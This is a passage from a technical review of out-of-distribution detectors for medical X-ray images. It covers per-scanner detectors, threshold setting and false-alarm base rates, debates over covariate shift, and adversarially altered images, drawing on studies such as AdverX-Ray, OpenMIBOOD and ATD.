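On the GE machine, the plain VAE ranks only 1.4% of pairs wrongly, against 7.6% for AdverX-Ray, though Caetano and colleagues call the two results close. The VAE may do better because GE's images are unusually smooth. Both the VAE's error and GLOW's likelihood tend to make smooth images look normal, so both scores would work well with GE as the ID data if nearly every other machine produced more fine detail. With Siemens, Konica or Philips as the ID data, both scores rank fewer than half of the pairs correctly, which would fit if the other machines' images were smoother. Comparing the machines' average spectra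 would test this explanation. If it is right, the VAE's score works only when the new images are less smooth than the training images, which a hospital with a single machine couldn't know beforehand.

More patches help, but with diminishing returns. Going from 16 to 64 lowers average FPR95 from 30.6% to 19.7%, and going from 64 to 512 lowers it only to 16.9%. The extra patches help most on the GE machine, though even with 512 the detector does worse there than the VAE. Scoring an image with 64 patches takes about 3 milliseconds, so using 512 would still be fast enough for chest X-rays. It could be too slow for fluoroscopy, which produces a stream of images.

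Each detector needed only about 190 to 350 training images and an average of 70 minutes of training, so even a small hospital could realistically train one for each machine.

It is less clear what the detectors recognise. Each machine in an image bank belongs to a particular hospital, with its own patients, positioning practices and image-processing software, so a detector could use any of these to identify the machine. That is acceptable for keeping out images from elsewhere, but it would be a problem for detecting faults, because a faulty machine still has the same patients and software. The study also doesn't state whether all of a patient's images went to the same side of the 70/30 split. If some patients appear on both sides, the ID test images may resemble the training images more closely than a new patient's would.

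Neither test includes a diagnostic classifier. We therefore don't know whether the X-rays that AdverX-Ray flags are the ones that a classifier would misread.

A hospital that already runs a classifier could try to detect a new machine with a post-hoc score instead. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 such scores on medical images. On microscope images of tumours where the main change was the slide scanner, 23 of them had an AUROC between 48% and 60%. The other, MDSEns, reached 99.2%. It measures how far an image's features are from those of the training classes at several layers of the classifier, including early ones, which respond to edges and colours. Most of the other scores use only the last layers, which are less likely to retain traces of the scanner.

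MDSEns needs some OOD images to set the weight of each layer, and it did much worse on images of a different tumour type from the same scanner. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its high scores elsewhere in the benchmark are due in large part to differences between scanners.

### Setting a threshold

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a detector in use needs one, such as the score that 95% of held-out ID images exceed. Training images are unsuitable for setting the threshold because the discriminator has learned to give those particular images high scores. The held-out images also need the same resizing and number of patches the detector will use.

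A new ID image scores below the k-th lowest of n held-out scores with an average probability of k/(n + 1). Using the fifth-lowest of 99 scores as the threshold therefore gives a false-alarm rate of 5% on average, but the true rate for any one set could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%. With the 50th-lowest of 999 scores, it would usually be between 4% and 6%. The held-out sets in the AdverX-Ray study have roughly 80 to 150 images each, so a threshold based on one of them would be rough. Several images of the same patient also give less information about the false-alarm rate than the same number from different patients.

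Accepting 95% of ID images is the convention for benchmarks, but it can be a poor choice in practice. Suppose a detector receives 10,000 images, of which 1% are OOD. It accepts 95% of the ID images and has an FPR95 of 10.6%, the average that Caetano and colleagues report for DisCoPatch on corrupted photographs.

- Of the 100 OOD images, the detector catches about 89 and misses about 11.
- Of the 9,900 ID images, it wrongly flags 5%, or 495.
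- It therefore raises about 584 alarms, of which 89, or 15%, are right.

In general, if a share π of the images is OOD, and the detector flags a share c of the OOD images and a share a of the ID images, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi)a}$$

A better detector would barely help at this threshold. Even if it caught all 100 OOD images, it would still raise 495 false alarms, and only 17% of its alarms would be correct. The share of OOD images matters far more. If half of the 10,000 images were OOD, as in AdverX-Ray's balanced test sets, 95% of alarms would be correct. If only one in 1,000 images were OOD, under 2% of alarms would be correct.

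The remedy is to accept more of the ID images, but the detector then misses more OOD ones. The table shows this trade-off for the same 10,000 images. The first row comes from the calculation above. The other two rows are only estimates, because they assume that ID and OOD scores follow bell curves with the same spread.

| ID images accepted | OOD images caught, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
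| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 89 | 495 | 15% |
| 99% | 71 | 99 | 42% |
| 99.9% | 42 | 10 | 81% |

The last row also needs many more held-out images. By the k/(n + 1) rule, a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 images, even with the lowest score as the threshold.

Waiting for several flagged images in a row can reveal a lasting fault in a machine with fewer false alarms. At the 95% threshold, three ID images in a row all fall below it with a probability of 0.05³, or about one in 8,000, if their scores are independent. This gives roughly one false alarm per 10,000 images instead of 495. Three images from a faulty machine would all be flagged about 71% of the time, and if the fault persists, the next few images give further chances to detect it. The scores won't be fully independent, since one unusual patient may have several X-rays taken, but counting at most one image per patient would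 reduce this problem. The method can't help with a fault that affects a single image, such as a patient who moved.

### Images that the classifier can still read

The calculation above treats every OOD image caught as a success. For covariate shift, researchers disagree about that, as the first section explained.

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a detector should flag new content but accept familiar content in changed conditions, because machine learning is supposed to generalise beyond its training data. One of their tests simulates a hospital that trains a COVID-19 classifier on chest X-rays from the Valencia image bank, which AdverX-Ray also uses. Chest X-rays from two other sources count as in-distribution, and bone X-rays and CT scans count as near-OOD. The test therefore penalises a detector for flagging another hospital's X-rays,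 which AdverX-Ray's test rewards.

Ordinary scores did very badly on the COVID-19 test. A classifier's highest class probability had a near-OOD AUROC of 21.7%, far worse than guessing. Yang and colleagues propose a score called SEM, which tries to cancel out the style of an image:

$$\text{SEM} = \log\frac{p(\text{late features})}{p(\text{style})}$$

The late features of a network reflect both content and style. To measure style alone, SEM uses the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first layer. If content and style are independent, dividing the density of the late features by the density of the style features leaves only the density of the content. SEM's AUROC was 97.2% on the near-OOD images but only 52.5% on CIFAR-10 photographs, which look nothing like a chest X-ray, so it doesn't reliably detect all new content.

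Zhang and colleagues take the same position in OpenOOD, and add that a classifier's ability to recognise blurry dogs is useless if it makes no prediction on flagged images. Most detectors they tested lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K when shifted images were counted as in-distribution. For example, the AUROC of the detector that uses the highest class probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8%.

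But the same experiment also gives a reason to flag shifted images. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% on the ordinary ID images to 54.4% on the combined set. Shifted images make up a little over half of that set, so the classifier must have classified only about a third of them correctly. Accepting them all would let many errors through.

(The full-spectrum test can also be unfair in another way. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that it ignores differences in style between the ID and OOD images. Its own benchmark, ImageNet-FS-X, matches the styles of the two sides.)

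Gutbrod and colleagues argue the opposite for medicine, where privacy rules often limit the training data. It may therefore be impossible to train a classifier that works on every scanner. In that case, recognising unfamiliar scanners may be more useful than trying to generalise to them. They want benchmarks to measure detection and generalisation separately.

A third approach, called failure detection, counts an image as ID if the classifier labels it correctly and as OOD if it doesn't, regardless of where the image came from (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, *ImageNet-OOD*, 2023). A blurry photo of a dog can therefore be ID for one classifier and OOD for another. The studies the paper cites all found that no modern detector beats the highest class probability at this task. One example in the paper suggests a reason. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich didn't change the classifier's answer,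 but two modern scores, ViM and ReAct, ranked the zoomed picture as much less normal.

Failure detection is the right standard when the detector's only job is to protect a classifier. Applying it means collecting labelled images from the new machine or setting, running both the detector and the classifier on them, and comparing the classifier's error rates on flagged and accepted images. If the classifier is wrong on 6% of accepted images and 7% of flagged ones, rejecting 100 flagged images would prevent 7 errors but discard 93 correct answers. Rejecting flagged images makes much more sense if the classifier is wrong on 40% of them and a radiologist has time to read them instead.

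The answer also depends on what an alarm does. An alarm from a stand-alone detector might only prompt a technician to check the X-ray machine. In that case, a drop in image quality is worth reporting even if the classifier still classifies the image correctly, and the X-ray can still go to the classifier. Blocking an image requires stronger evidence, because each false alarm delays a patient's result. A hospital could use one detector for both purposes, with a different threshold for each.

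### Images altered to fool the detector

The shifts so far have been accidental, but someone can also alter an image deliberately, with changes too small for a person to notice, to make an OOD image pass or an ID image fail. In 2022, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested a range of detectors, including several that earlier researchers had designed to resist such changes, in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*

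When the attacker could alter both ID and OOD images, every earlier detector in the main comparison did worse than guessing. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, for example, the AUROC of OpenGAN's feature version fell from 97.1% on unaltered images to 26.6% on altered ones. AUROC can fall below 50% because the attacker lowers the scores of ID images and raises those of OOD images until their order reverses. Altering both is a severe test, and some of the hardened detectors stayed above 50% when only one side was altered. Earlier evaluations had overstated the strength of these defences, partly because some had attacked the classifier instead of the detector's score.

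The proposed remedy, the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD), builds on OpenGAN. It trains a discriminator on three kinds of input:

- **Real ID images**, altered to look OOD to the current discriminator.
- **Real outliers**, altered to look ID. The experiments used photographs of food.
- **Generated features**, left unaltered. The generator already tries to fool the discriminator, so Azizmalayeri and colleagues see no need to attack its output as well.

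For real images, the features come from a classifier that was itself trained to resist small alterations. The full method reached an AUROC of 69.3% on altered images. Replacing this classifier with an ordinary one lowered that to 2.9%, and training the discriminator only on unaltered images lowered it to 51.1%.

ATD scored 69.3%, far above the best earlier result of 41.5%, but it still ranked nearly a third of the pairs in the wrong order. The protection also slightly reduces performance on unaltered images, where ATD scored 94.3% against 97.1% for OpenGAN. ATD also trains on real outliers, so it loses one of the main advantages of generated negatives.

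(Azizmalayeri and colleagues also note that OpenGAN uses the statistics of the current test batch, which leaks information between images. They ran ATD with stored statistics to avoid this. The leak may have helped OpenGAN in its original tests, as batches of whole images helped DisCoPatch.)

Deliberately altered images are a minor concern when monitoring an X-ray machine, since a worn-out sensor doesn't adapt to the detector. They matter more for a service that accepts uploaded images from people who benefit if a particular image gets through. There are no published results for DisCoPatch or AdverX-Ray against such attacks, and both use batch normalisation, which can make networks rely on fragile features. Until someone tests them, it is safer to assume that a determined attacker could get past either one.
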